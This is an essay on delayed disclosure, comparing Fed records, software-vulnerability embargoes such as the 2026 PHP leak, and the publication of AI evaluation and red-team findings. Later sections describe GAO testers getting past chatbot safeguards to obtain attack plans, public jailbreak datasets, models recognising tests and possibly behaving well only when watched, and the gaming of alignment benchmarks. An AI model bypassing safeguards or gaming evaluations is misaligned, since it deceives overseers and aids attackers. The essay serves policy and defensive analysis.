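The Fed may soon change its policy on minutes and transcripts. American Banker's *'We have a task force for that'* reports that a review Warsh announced in June 2026 covers both, with recommendations expected by the end of the year. Robert Hetzel, formerly of the Richmond Fed, wants the opposite of what Warsh has proposed. He argues that publishing transcripts and staff forecasts sooner would increase accountability (Koroes, 2026, *Ex-Richmond Fed official calls for greater FOMC transparency*).

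The 1993 change shows how people behaved when they had expected permanent secrecy and then learned that the records would be published after five years. They might have behaved differently with a delay of one year or ten, so this evidence can't settle how long the delay should be.

The Federal Reserve publishes transcripts of its policy meetings after about five years, which is too late for anyone to correct a bad decision. It partly deals with this by announcing each decision the same day and releasing minutes three weeks later. The minutes summarise the arguments without saying who made most of them. The public can therefore challenge a policy early but must wait for the transcripts to judge individual policymakers.

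### Naming banks that borrow from the Fed

A central banker can avoid the transcript only by staying silent, but a bank that fears publicity can choose not to borrow. The Fed lends to banks that are short of cash so that they don't have to sell assets in a hurry or stop lending to their own customers. If depositors learn that a bank has borrowed, they may think it is failing and withdraw their money. Fear of this reaction, known as stigma, can stop even healthy banks from borrowing.

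The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires the Fed to name its borrowers and publish the amounts, interest rates and collateral, but only after a delay. For an ordinary loan, the deadline is the end of the eighth quarter after the one in which the bank borrowed. For a loan made on 15 February 2026, that is 31 March 2028. For an emergency lending programme, the deadline is one year after the Fed ends the programme. If the programme lasts two years, a bank can stay unnamed for up to three years if it borrows on the first day, but for only one year if it borrows on the last.

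The clearest evidence on naming borrowers comes from an unplanned disclosure during the Great Depression. The Reconstruction Finance Corporation, a government lender, began making secret loans to banks in February 1932. That August, an official of the House of Representatives published partial lists of the borrowers. Anbil (2018), in *Managing stigma during a financial crisis*, compared borrowers on the lists with borrowers left off them and found that depositors withdrew more from the named banks. The 2017 version of *Managing Stigma during a Financial Crisis* adds that the stigma on banks named early faded once later lists named others. Naming many borrowers together may therefore do less harm than naming them one at a time.

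The leak also changed who borrowed. Banks could still borrow confidentially from the Fed. Anbil and Vossmeyer (2019), in *The Quality of Banks at Stigmatized Lending Facilities*, found that stronger banks did so, while only weaker banks with smaller cash reserves kept using the exposed lender. When that happens, depositors have better reason to distrust any bank on the list, which gives healthy banks even more reason to stay away.

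A two-year delay should do much less damage. The 1932 lists named banks within months of borrowing, during a banking crisis and before federal deposit insurance existed. Anya Kleymenova's *Consequences of Mandated Bank Liquidity Disclosures* studies a closer case, the Fed's loans during the 2007–09 financial crisis, which it disclosed after losing a freedom-of-information case. Investors reacted fairly well, and the banks' cost of raising money fell. But the banks then held more cash-like assets and fewer risky ones, which suggests they wanted to avoid needing the Fed again. They were also preparing for stricter liquidity rules, so the fear of being named may not be the only reason.

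Banks avoided borrowing from the Fed even before Dodd-Frank. Armantier, Ghysels and colleagues (2015), in *Discount Window Stigma during the 2007–2008 Financial Crisis*, estimate that banks were willing to pay about 0.44 percentage points more to borrow elsewhere. On a $100 million loan, that is roughly $37,000 a month. The law's naming rule can't have created this reluctance. It may have added to it, but none of these studies isolates how much.

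Stigma can also outlast a two-year delay. In 1933 the US government closed every bank and let the sounder ones reopen first. Jaremski, Richardson and Vossmeyer (2023), in *Signals and Stigmas from Banking Interventions*, found that banks that reopened late carried a stigma for a decade. Money moved from them to banks with better reputations, but this had no measurable effect on how quickly local economies recovered. So a disclosure can badly hurt the institution it names without hurting the public as much.

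### Bank examinations

Bank examiners read loan files, question managers and rate each bank from 1 (strong) to 5 (close to failing). The bank and its supervisors see the findings immediately, but the rules forbid the bank from publishing them. Supervisors do publish formal enforcement orders, so some serious cases become public.

When reports are confidential, an examiner can write that a bank couldn't survive a sudden loss of deposits, and depositors won't read the warning and withdraw their money. Managers also have less reason to hide a problem if only the examiner will hear about it. Outsiders can't read the reports, so it is hard to measure how much franker confidentiality makes managers. Examiners can also demand documents, so they don't depend entirely on what managers choose to tell them.

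While supervisory findings stay confidential, outsiders can't tell whether supervisors acted on them. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times the average for similar banks. The public learned this seven weeks later from a Federal Reserve review, which also concluded that the Fed's supervisors had not made the bank fix its problems quickly enough. Publishing the findings earlier might have put pressure on both the bank and the Fed, but might also have started the run on deposits sooner.

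### Risk assessments written for later publication

Nobody has run a similar test on AI developers, so any lesson for their risk assessments is an inference from central banking. Central bankers speak under their own names, and readers can later compare their judgments with what happened to inflation and jobs. An AI risk assessment often appears under a company's name and may concern a disaster so unlikely that years without one would be little evidence of who was right.

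The evidence still suggests that delayed publication can improve the work behind an assessment if the people who write it care how outsiders will judge them. They are more likely to care if they sign it. Evaluators inside AI companies may care more about what their managers think now than about what outsiders will think in five years.

Publication may also encourage assessors to agree. Suppose four assessors put the chance of a serious safeguard failure at 2% and a fifth puts it at 12%, making the average 4%. If the fifth is new and lowers their estimate to match the others after hearing the team leader, the published figure will be 2% and the team will appear unanimous. The company could reduce this risk by collecting written estimates before anyone speaks and publishing the full range. It could leave exploratory discussions unrecorded, as the Bank of England does, but require each assessor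 to explain their final judgment in writing.

Voluntary reports of problems need more protection than routine assessments. A developer that asks a government institute for help with a weakness is like a bank asking for a loan, and may not ask if it expects to be named. Naming developers late and in groups would help, but some would probably still not ask. If the law required every developer to report such weaknesses, readers could infer less about a developer from its report, and staying silent would break the law.

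## Software flaws: attacks and fixes before and after publication

A report of a software flaw can help someone break into a computer. This makes it a closer precedent for red-team findings than a central bank's transcript, which can embarrass the people in it but doesn't help attackers. Researchers have measured how quickly companies wrote fixes, and how often attackers struck, before and after flaws became public.

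### How coordinated disclosure works

Most security researchers follow coordinated disclosure. The researcher privately reports the flaw to the vendor (the company or group that makes the software) and sets a date for publishing the details. The vendor then works on a fix, or patch. The details come out with the fix, some time after it, or on the set date if the vendor has not produced one.

CERT/CC publishes details of a flaw 45 days after the first report, whether or not a fix exists. The Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws from researchers and passes them to vendors, gives vendors 120 days. Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' software, gives them 90 days, or seven if attackers are already using the flaw. If a vendor meets the 90-day deadline, Project Zero publishes the details 30 days after the fix, so that users have time to install it. For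 example, the deadline for a flaw reported on 2 March is 31 May, but if the vendor releases a fix on 20 April, Project Zero publishes the details on 20 May.

In July 2025 Project Zero began a trial of an extra, earlier step. About a week after reporting a flaw, it names the vendor, the product and the deadline, without technical details. Many products contain components made by someone else, and Project Zero wanted the makers of those products to know a fix was coming. In June 2025 OpenAI had adopted a looser policy for flaws it finds in other people's software, which leaves the timetable open by default.

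From 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires a manufacturer that learns of attacks on its product to warn officials within 24 hours and send a fuller report within 72 hours. The public doesn't automatically see either report.

### Does publication bring fixes sooner?

Vendors seem to work faster once a flaw is public. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, combined records from CERT/CC and the security site SecurityFocus. They found that disclosure multiplied the chance of a fix at any given moment by nearly two and a half. For example, if vendors each had a 10% chance of finishing a fix in any week while the flaw was secret, about 34% would finish within four weeks. If the flaw were public, about 65% would.

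An effect that large would cut the best delay in the earlier model, which uses invented figures for harm, from 4.2 months to about 1.4. Vendors also responded faster to severe flaws, and more slowly to flaws that CERT/CC had not disclosed. Who publishes apparently matters, so a deadline set by an unknown tester may put less pressure on an AI developer than one set by a body the developer has to deal with again.

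Customers seem to behave differently. The security firm Kenna and the Cyentia Institute, a research company, studied 473 flaws that attackers had used. According to Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development*, security teams took longer to deal with a flaw when exploit code (a working program that uses the flaw) appeared before the patch, even after the patch came out.

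These results are compatible because a vendor writes a fix once, while thousands of customers each have to install it. Publication can make the vendor write the fix sooner without helping a hospital whose two technicians already have a backlog install it. The Kenna result may overstate the harm from early publication. Researchers sometimes publish before a patch because the vendor has ignored them, and customers of a neglectful vendor may be slow to patch for reasons unrelated to early publication.

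### What happens to the number of attacks

Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, found that flaws with a patch drew more attacks on average than either secret flaws or public ones without a patch.

When a patch was the first public news of a flaw, attacks jumped and then gradually declined. This seems to be because the patch shows attackers where the flaw was, and they can count on many users not having installed it. When the flaw was already public, the patch reduced attacks, though they slowly rose again later. Coordinated disclosure aims to release the news and the fix together, which is when the jump occurs. That is still better for anyone who installs the fix the same day, but worse for people who take a month.

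Keeping a flaw secret doesn't stop attacks by people who already know about it. In *Before We Knew It*, Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitras (2012) searched records from 11 million computers for attacks that nobody had noticed at the time. They identified 18 flaws that attackers had used before publication, including 11 not previously known to have been used this way. These attacks lasted 312 days on average, far longer than a 90-day disclosure deadline, but most reached few computers. After publication, the number of attacks rose by a factor of 2 to 100,000.

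In *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015), Sabyasachi Mitra and Sam Ransbotham compared software flaws disclosed in full to everyone at once with flaws disclosed through a limited channel that gave vendors and defenders time to prepare. After full disclosure, the first attack came sooner, and attacks spread faster and reached more of the possible targets. The total number of attacks did not differ.

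Kenna and Cyentia looked at flaws that attackers went on to use. For about a third of them, exploit code came out before the patch, giving attackers an estimated average head start of 47 days. But more than 80% of the flaws had a patch by the time they entered the CVE List, the public catalogue that numbers each known flaw, so coordination usually worked even for flaws that were later exploited.

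#### Why the studies disagree

Bilge and Dumitras found a very large increase in attacks after publication, while Mitra and Ransbotham found no change in total attacks. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang found that attacks on secret flaws rose slowly until publication and then fell quickly.

The findings differ partly because the studies compared different things. Bilge and Dumitras chose flaws that a few attackers were already using quietly. A rise from ten attacks to 10,000 is a thousandfold increase, but it is weak evidence about a flaw that no attacker knew of. Mitra and Ransbotham compared flaws that all became public in some form. Suppose two flaws each lead to 1,000 attacks in a year, but the one published in full has 700 of them in the first month and the other has 200. A company that needs a month to install patches is much safer with limited disclosure, but one that never installs them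 gains nothing.

The other difficulty is that security software mostly detects attacks that someone has already described, so publishing a flaw can reveal attacks that were already happening. Kenna and Cyentia conceded that exploit code might help people detect attacks as well as carry them out. Bilge and Dumitras reduced this problem by searching old records for files later identified as malicious, but they could still miss attacks that nobody ever identified.

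None of the five studies could randomize which flaws were published early, the way NASD did with bonds. The evidence is good enough to reject some simple claims, such as that secrecy keeps attackers out or that publication doesn't make vendors move faster. It isn't good enough to show whether 90 days is better than 60.

### The PHP leak of October 2026

By some estimates, more than 70% of websites use the programming language PHP. In 2024 one of its developers was fixing a problem that an outside audit had found when he or she noticed signs of a worse one. The security team designed several fixes, but each had serious drawbacks, and the team struggled to agree on one. Nobody had shown that an attack was possible, so the work kept stalling. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) calls the delay "a structural failure".

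On 11 August 2026 Calif, a security firm auditing PHP, reported that an attacker could use the flaw to run commands on a server. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying problem that day. The problem had gone unresolved since 2024. Once these reports showed that it was dangerous, the team made the fix its top priority and planned to release it on 22 October, 72 days later. The team resembles the slow vendor in the earlier deadline model, although indecision and a shortage of staff caused its delay, rather than a wish to save money.

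#### How the secret got out

Close to 100 vendors were preparing for the release, according to a PHP Foundation board member quoted in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026). Two days before the release, information about the flaws leaked in several places. *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team* (Daubois, 2026) describes an anonymous forum post, a leaked screenshot and a security company's public confirmation that the flaws were real. Calif also published a demonstration video by mistake. Tom's Hardware reported that the forum user later said they hadn't known about the restrictions.

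The PHP team brought the release forward by a day. Redmond (2026) reported in *Critical PHP Security Release Coming Tomorrow (October 21)* that the team had also reserved the right to release it even sooner if details became public or attacks began. Those are sensible reasons to release early, but the team couldn't act on them immediately because distributors were still packaging the fix.

Chainguard, a company that supplies ready-built software, published its fixed version more than six hours before everyone else. Its chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said that other security companies had confirmed attacks. Nils Adermann of the PHP Foundation replied that they had seen only failed attempts. Barnes sides with Adermann, arguing that someone is always probing, so no embargo could last if probing counted as an attack. The early release protected Chainguard's users, but it also let attackers study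 the fix while other users waited. The dispute might have been shorter if the vendors had agreed beforehand on what counted as an attack and who would decide.

Daubois says the rumours correctly described how serious the flaw was, but got most of the details wrong and left out the measure that would have helped people waiting for the fix. Greig (2026) reported in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* that companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline. An organisation keeping a dangerous finding secret could prepare for a leak by writing a short public notice in advance, with safe advice and nothing that helps an attacker.

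#### What attackers did

Amazon saw attempts to use the flaws as early as 17 October, three days before the public leak. Many vendors already knew about the flaws by then, so the attempts might have come from a private leak, an independent discovery or testing. OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026), which is based on decoy servers that record attacks, reports a first suspicious request seven hours after the leak and about 16 hours before the fix.

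*PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that attempts multiplied shortly after the patches appeared. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang would have predicted this jump. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, counted millions of attempts, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials said on 22 October that none had worked, according to *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026).

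That changed within a week. Attackers broke into a researcher's decoy servers, and on 28 October *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) reported 24 compromised firewalls and a breach connected to the US government. The attacks were still far smaller than many had feared. Most of the public exploit code didn't work on normally configured servers, so luck may have limited the damage more than the embargo did.

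Few users had installed the fix a day after its release. *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow as experts downplay viability* (Greig, 2026) cites a count from 22 October of more than 41 million internet-facing PHP services on affected versions and about one million on a fixed one, so roughly one in 42 had the fix. The security group Cisco Talos estimated that about half of the vulnerable systems might never get a patch. *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports that PHP patched seven more critical flaws in November, including one left by an incomplete repair of the October problem.

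### How much faster AI makes attackers

The time between a patch and an attack was shrinking before AI models could do much of an attacker's work. Google's security firm Mandiant put the average at 63 days for 2018–19, 32 days for 2021–22 and five days for 2023. AI can't explain most of that fall, so it isn't necessarily the cause of a fast attack now.

The PHP case is better evidence of what AI adds. On Friday 16 October, one of the researchers told Chainguard that something was coming in PHP. By Lorenc's account, the company found the flaw that night, using its own tools and a frontier AI model with a basic prompt to look for bad vulnerabilities. It learned the details only the next day. Chainguard had an interest in making the discovery sound easy, since this was part of its reason for breaking the embargo. But if the account is right, the only clue it needed to find the flaw was the product's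 name.

This is a problem for Project Zero's early notices, which reveal the product and the vendor. Before AI, an attacker with only that information still faced months of reading. Project Zero could still justify the notices because they also help defenders, but the balance may have shifted toward attackers.

The matching reports from Calif and OpenAI on 11 August suggest that independent discovery has become more likely too, but the evidence is limited because Calif had begun its audit on 30 July under an OpenAI programme. People with similar interests were therefore examining the same code at the same time, and criminals may choose their targets differently.

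Turning the discovery into a reliable attack was much harder. Greig quotes Spencer McIntyre of VulnCheck, a security firm that managed it, calling the work "far from trivial". Two days after the release, most people who were trying still hadn't succeeded. For this flaw, AI seems to have shortened the search a great deal, but there is less evidence that it shortened the work of building a reliable attack.

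Whether and how a 90-day deadline should change depends on what AI speeds up. In the earlier model, the best delay stays the same if AI adds equally to the harm from public and secret flaws. If AI mainly helps attackers find secret flaws, waiting protects users less. For example, raising the monthly harm during secrecy from 2 to 6 cuts the best delay from 4.2 months to about 2.8.

AI can also help vendors write and test fixes, which is another reason for a shorter deadline. But it also means they have more reports to read. Between 1 July and mid-October, the PHP security team published 15 flaws and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicated or impossible to reproduce. A small team with that workload might miss a 30-day deadline through no fault of its own. Mitra and Ransbotham found that full disclosure did more damage when defenders had many flaws to deal with at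 once, and with AI that may always be the case.

The extra 30 days of secrecy after a fix looks harder to justify, because attackers can study the fix as soon as they have it, without waiting for the finder to publish the details. If AI helps them do this, the finder's silence may mostly inconvenience defenders who want to check whether the fix works. A vendor could gain more by making installation automatic than by negotiating another month of secrecy.

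A single deadline for all flaws is becoming a poor rule. A shorter deadline with a fixed extension for hard repairs would suit the PHP case better, because the PHP team needed ten weeks of intense work even after it understood the danger. The finder could ask for evidence of progress before agreeing to the extension.

### The cryptography announcement of December 2026

The PHP team had a fix to release, but a weakness in the mathematics behind an encryption method may be impossible to fix, in which case everyone who relies on the method has to replace it.

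On Wednesday 2 December 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged organisations to speed up that kind of replacement, citing private disclosures from AI companies. The same day, the NSA and two other government bodies said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Caputo, Pantazi and Kay report in *The world is not ending* (2026) that the mixed messages left even cybersecurity experts unsure how serious the problem was.

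Anthropic and OpenAI, which both develop large AI models, gave more details in a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026). They said that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had promptly told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. The findings do not affect the new US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which rest on different mathematics and are designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their own systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027.

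They did not name the affected algorithms, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

#### What the public could check

Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in current use, The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). Tiered disclosure worked as intended here, giving outsiders some confirmation beyond the companies' word.

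Withholding the dates is harder to justify on safety grounds. An attacker would learn very little about the mathematics from a date, but without one outsiders cannot judge whether the companies reported the weaknesses "promptly". The companies may have a good reason, for instance if the dates would reveal which model made the discovery. They could at least publish a hash commitment, a short code that would later let them prove that their secret documents had not changed.

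Reassurances about an undisclosed flaw also reveal information about it. The Financial Times reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance, according to Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026). That probably reassured banks, but it also lets anyone searching for the weakness rule out RSA-2048. Two laboratories have already found such weaknesses separately, and the companies point out that laboratories outside the United States are also doing research. The weaknesses may therefore not stay secret long enough for the replacement to be completed.

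The companies set no date for publishing the rest. A deadline of 90 days would make little sense when they expect to need months to move their own systems, and much of the internet will take longer. Publication could do harm even after everyone has switched, because switching can't protect messages that someone has already copied and stored. But the public can't tell whether this is a delay or permanent secrecy, as with the material that ARC Evals held back in 2023. The government and the companies could commit to a review every six months and publish whatever no longer needs protection.

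#### What markets did

Investors had to guess, and rumours had already spread that AI models were close to solving P versus NP, a mathematical problem with implications for encryption. On 30 November Anthropic announced a theoretical attack on some post-quantum encryption. Independent cryptographers called the attack impractical, and it is unrelated to the weaknesses announced on 5 December. The NSA's warning followed. Caputo and colleagues report that cryptocurrencies fell sharply over the following days and cybersecurity stocks rose sharply.

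Bitcoin depends on digital signatures to prove that an owner has authorised a payment, and the joint statement did not say whether the mathematics behind them was affected. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports that bitcoin rose about 3% after the statement, from about $43,300 to nearly $44,700, but lost the gain by mid-afternoon. A few hours of trading is weak evidence, but the price movement is consistent with investors having learned that there was no emergency while still not knowing what was affected.

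The fall in prices hurt people who sold in a panic, while an employee or official who learned of the warning on 1 December could have profited by betting against bitcoin that afternoon. The temptation is the same as in the days before a Schedule 13D filing, except that here the people who knew included staff at two AI companies and several government agencies. Banning everyone who knew from trading until publication would be an easy precaution.

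### Which AI findings resemble a patchable flaw

Evidence from software flaws is a good guide to disclosing an AI finding only when somebody can fix the problem and get the fix to the people at risk. The table sorts the main kinds of finding by whether this is possible.

| Finding | Who can repair it | When the repair takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| A way past the safeguards of a model on the developer's own servers | The developer | As soon as the developer updates the servers |
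| A way past the safeguards of several companies' models | Each company separately | When the slowest company finishes |
| A safeguard weakness in a model that people have downloaded | Nobody can force a repair on existing copies | Only for users who choose to update |
| A flaw that a model finds in other people's software | The software's maker | When users install the patch |
| A mathematical weakness in an encryption method | Nobody, but users can replace the method | After a replacement that may take years |
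| A dangerous capability, such as expert help with a biological weapon | Nobody, once others have the model | When outside defences improve |

Repairing a model on the developer's own servers avoids the problem PHP had, where systems remained unpatched long after the fix. Attackers also don't get a copy of the fix to study, so we might expect a smaller jump in attacks after the repair. They can still send the model questions and look for changes, and the repair may be incomplete, as PHP's October fix was. An independent tester should therefore try variants of the reported prompts before a developer declares the finding closed and the deadline met.

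When several companies share a weakness, telling only one of them leaves the others exposed once the details come out, but telling more companies makes a leak more likely. PHP's embargo, which included close to 100 vendors, lasted until two days before the planned release. Far fewer companies develop leading AI models, so a secret should be easier to keep for a few weeks, though perhaps not for many months.

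Downloaded AI models are like old PHP versions that no longer receive patches. VirusTotal, which analyses malicious software, found at least 758,000 internet addresses running such versions, out of 5.1 million running PHP. Owners who want to be safe can move to a supported version. But someone who downloads an AI model to misuse it wants the weakness to stay, so an update won't help even if the developer offers one.

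A dangerous capability in a model that only its developer controls is an intermediate case, because the developer may be unable to remove the capability but can restrict who uses the model or strengthen its safeguards. A tester could set a deadline for that work and keep the hazardous details out of the report whether or not the developer meets it.

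## Observed effects of publishing AI evaluation results

Evaluators have published several hundred reports on leading AI models since 2023, so we can look for both the harm that critics of publication fear and the accountability that supporters expect. Researchers have counted how often companies publicly respond to these findings, but there is much less evidence on harm.

### Looking for misuse

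Nobody seems to have documented a case in which someone used a published AI evaluation or red-team report to carry out an attack. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) mentions gunmen in Florida and Canada who, according to the authorities, used AI to plan mass shootings, and users in Yemen who tried and failed to build missiles with a model's help. But no public evidence connects any of them to an evaluation report.

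This is only weak evidence that publication is safe. Attackers rarely explain where they got an idea, and police who recover a suspect's chatbot history may never learn what the suspect read beforehand. Several hundred reports are also too few to rule out a rare disaster. By the rule of thumb applied earlier to share trades, even 450 harmless reports would be consistent with a one in 150 risk of disaster per report.

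Evaluators also often leave out the details most likely to help an attacker. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) tested AI agents on software flaws, some of them not yet public. The researchers told the software makers about the real flaws and published anonymised results. They withheld the private targets, the attack instructions, the patches and the raw records of the agents' actions. They accept that this limits others' ability to rerun the tests.

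*From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) sets a similar limit on what it discloses. It measures how people can plant material online so that AI search tools will cite it. The researchers published their measurements because companies already sell this service and defenders need to know how serious the problem is, but they won't release the templates for producing the material.

So the record so far mostly concerns reports with the most dangerous parts missing. It can't show what would happen if evaluators published everything.

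### How jailbreaks spread

People also share safeguard weaknesses on websites and criminal forums, without removing the details that make them exploitable. The website JailbreakChat used to let people upload jailbreaks (prompts that bypass a model's safeguards) and vote on whether they worked.

For *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) combined archived copies of that site with other collections into a dataset of 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests from February to December 2023. They trained a detector on the first month and ran it on the rest. It missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later.

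Piet and colleagues then retrained the detector every week on its own past decisions, without any new human labels. This cut the share of jailbreaks it missed from 4% to 0.3%, while it wrongly flagged only one harmless request in 1,000. Public jailbreaks had changed slowly enough for an automatic defence to keep up. A public list of jailbreaks can therefore help defenders as well as attackers, though the test was fairly gentle. The researchers assumed that attackers weren't trying to evade the detector, and they estimated each jailbreak's popularity from votes because they couldn't observe its use.

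Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, used a collection of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels to study how criminals use AI. Jailbreaks shared there usually worked for a few days or a week, and there was little sign that they were very useful. Beginners got more out of ready-made attack scripts, while skilled criminals used AI mostly for ordinary programming tasks. AI had made more difference to social media bots, search-engine fraud and some romance scams.

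Hughes and colleagues provide the best direct evidence on misuse, and it is moderately reassuring about small-time cybercrime. It doesn't cover governments or serious organised crime, and it predates the models of autumn 2026. They also point out that cybercriminals rarely invent new kinds of attack and instead adapt what academics, security companies and governments have developed. Researchers therefore have reason to be careful about what they publish, even if jailbreaks have so far been of little use to most criminals.

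Shared jailbreaks don't last long, which might also be an argument against delay. Suppose a developer blocks a jailbreak within a week if it is public but would take two months if it were reported privately. Publication would then make the repair almost nine times as fast. In the earlier model, there was no case for delay once publication made repairs 3.3 times as fast. But we don't know the real ratio because we lack comparable figures for privately reported jailbreaks.

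### Attention hazards

The best historical evidence that drawing attention to a dangerous idea can create risk, even without instructions, comes from al-Qaeda. In a 1999 memo, Osama bin Laden's deputy Ayman al-Zawahiri wrote that the group had become aware of chemical and biological weapons only because its enemies kept warning that such weapons were easy to make. The journalist Alan Cullison found the memo on a computer he bought in Kabul in 2001 and published it in The Atlantic in 2004.

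Al-Zawahiri was writing privately to a colleague, with no obvious reason to mislead, so the memo is good evidence that attention hazards are real, though poor evidence of how large they are. Al-Qaeda started a weapons programme but isn't known to have carried out a biological attack. The warnings also came from years of public debate, which no single report could match.

In AI, the closest example is a harmless one, METR's account of how a description of its GPT-4 tests inspired the creator of Auto-GPT.

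An attention hazard should be greatest when an idea is new. By late 2026 anyone who followed the news knew that a chatbot might help with an attack, so another general warning would add little risk. A report could still draw attention to something new by naming a product with weak safeguards, or by revealing that an approach most people had dismissed works.

### The Accountability Office's covert tests

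The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates on behalf of Congress, tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026 without telling their developers. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that each of the four produced feasible information for planning an attack within 12 hours, two for a bombing and two for an attack on the electrical grid. All four had safeguards that reacted at some point, for example by refusing a request, but the testers got past them with common techniques. GAO checked the plans through its own research and interviews with experts.

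The table shows what the public report contains and what GAO withheld. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) quotes GAO official Kevin Walsh, who said the agency left out the prompts and attack instructions for safety reasons.

| Subject | Published | Withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Products | All four names | Which product received which scenario |
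| Conversations | Summaries, including the refusals | The prompts and the techniques that got past the safeguards |
| Attack plans | The type of attack, and whether the product suggested a place and time | The instructions |

GAO finished the report on 16 October and released it on 18 November. GAO normally lets the member of Congress who requested a report delay its release for up to 30 days, so the gap may have been unrelated to any fixes the companies were making. But the tests were about half a year old by the release date. All four companies told GAO that they had improved their products since the tests, and ABC News reports that GAO shared its findings with companies that asked.

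GAO says that the information wasn't new, but that the models assembled it in hours instead of weeks or months. The public report is therefore mainly an attention hazard, because it confirms that four popular products can do this work. The report had been out for less than three weeks by 5 December, which is too short to judge whether it has encouraged anyone.

#### What anonymous results conceal

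The public lost fairly little here by not knowing which result belonged to which product. Since all four products failed, readers know that each company had a problem. They can't rank the products, but GAO tested each one only once, on one scenario, so a ranking could easily have been due to chance.

Naming products is more useful when they behave differently. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* describes tests of ten chatbots by the Center for Countering Digital Hate and CNN in late 2025. Researchers posing as 13-year-old boys tried 18 scenarios. Eight of the ten chatbots were willing to help plan violence, and only Claude "reliably discouraged" it. Parents and schools could act on those results, but someone planning an attack could also use them to choose a chatbot. A few months later, Claude was one of the four products that gave GAO's testers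 a viable plan, so a chatbot that does well in one test may still help a more determined tester.

The GAO case also shows that an audit's results depend heavily on what the auditor counts. Markus Brinsa, who runs a consultancy, describes the companies' letters to GAO in *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (2026). According to Brinsa, OpenAI reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's responses and judged that three fell short of its current policy, a pass rate of more than 99%. FedScoop reports that one company sorted the responses to more than 300 prompts roughly equally into harmless answers, refusals and attempts to steer the user towards something safer.

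Walsh replied that the testers had still got the information they wanted. Both descriptions can be accurate, because an attacker who is refused 300 times needs only a few useful answers. An outsider who saw only the company's pass rate would be falsely reassured. Reports on safeguards should therefore state how often persistent testers got what they wanted, as well as how many individual answers were acceptable.

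### Leaked tests and models that recognise them

GAO's testers began with prepared prompts from academic studies, a US standards agency and the research organisation MITRE. Brinsa reports that these prompts failed on all four products, and that the testers succeeded only after they began improvising.

This could mean that publication worked, because developers saw the prompts and fixed the weaknesses, or that the models only learned to refuse those particular prompts. The testers' later success fits the second explanation better, but the old prompts may not have been very good.

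Tests of programming ability provide stronger evidence of leakage. SWE-bench is a widely used set of real software bugs that a model has to fix. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Shanchao Liang and colleagues (2025) gave models the description of each bug without the code and asked which file contained the bug. The highest accuracy was 76%, compared with 53% for bugs from projects outside the benchmark. Some bug descriptions give strong hints, but the difference suggests that the models partly remembered the answers. It doesn't show how much of a normal SWE-bench score comes from memory, since the models still have to write the fix.

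Models can also recognise a test they have never seen. Joe Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, mixed test conversations with ordinary ones and asked models to tell them apart. The best model scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A model that can do this might behave well only during tests, although the study didn't measure whether any model did.

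Published reports may make tests easier to recognise. In 2025 Anthropic reported that an early version of Claude Opus 4, whose training data included transcripts of one of the company's published safety experiments, sometimes repeated details from the experiment's fictional scenario. This is good evidence that published transcripts can affect a later model's behaviour. It is much less clear whether a short public description of a test has the same effect, because a model can also get clues from unnatural wording or an implausible situation.

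Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that the problem extends to alignment benchmarks, which test whether a model behaves as its developers intended. Companies report their results, but it is hard to tell whether training taught the models to game the tests. Keeping the questions secret makes gaming harder, but then outsiders can't judge whether the questions were any good. One way around this is to publish the method and a few sample questions and let an independent tester keep the rest.

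### What companies did about published findings

Publication can hold a developer to account only if it leads to some response. In *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in November 2026, Stephen Casper and three colleagues looked for public evidence of such responses. They collected 449 reports on leading AI models that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 separate findings.

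Many of the findings weren't about a problem that a particular company could fix, so Casper and colleagues kept 211 that were unfavourable, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and might count as a safety hazard under the industry's own published rules. They found no specific and proportionate public response from the company for 154 (86%) of the 179 findings that met their criteria for significant risk.

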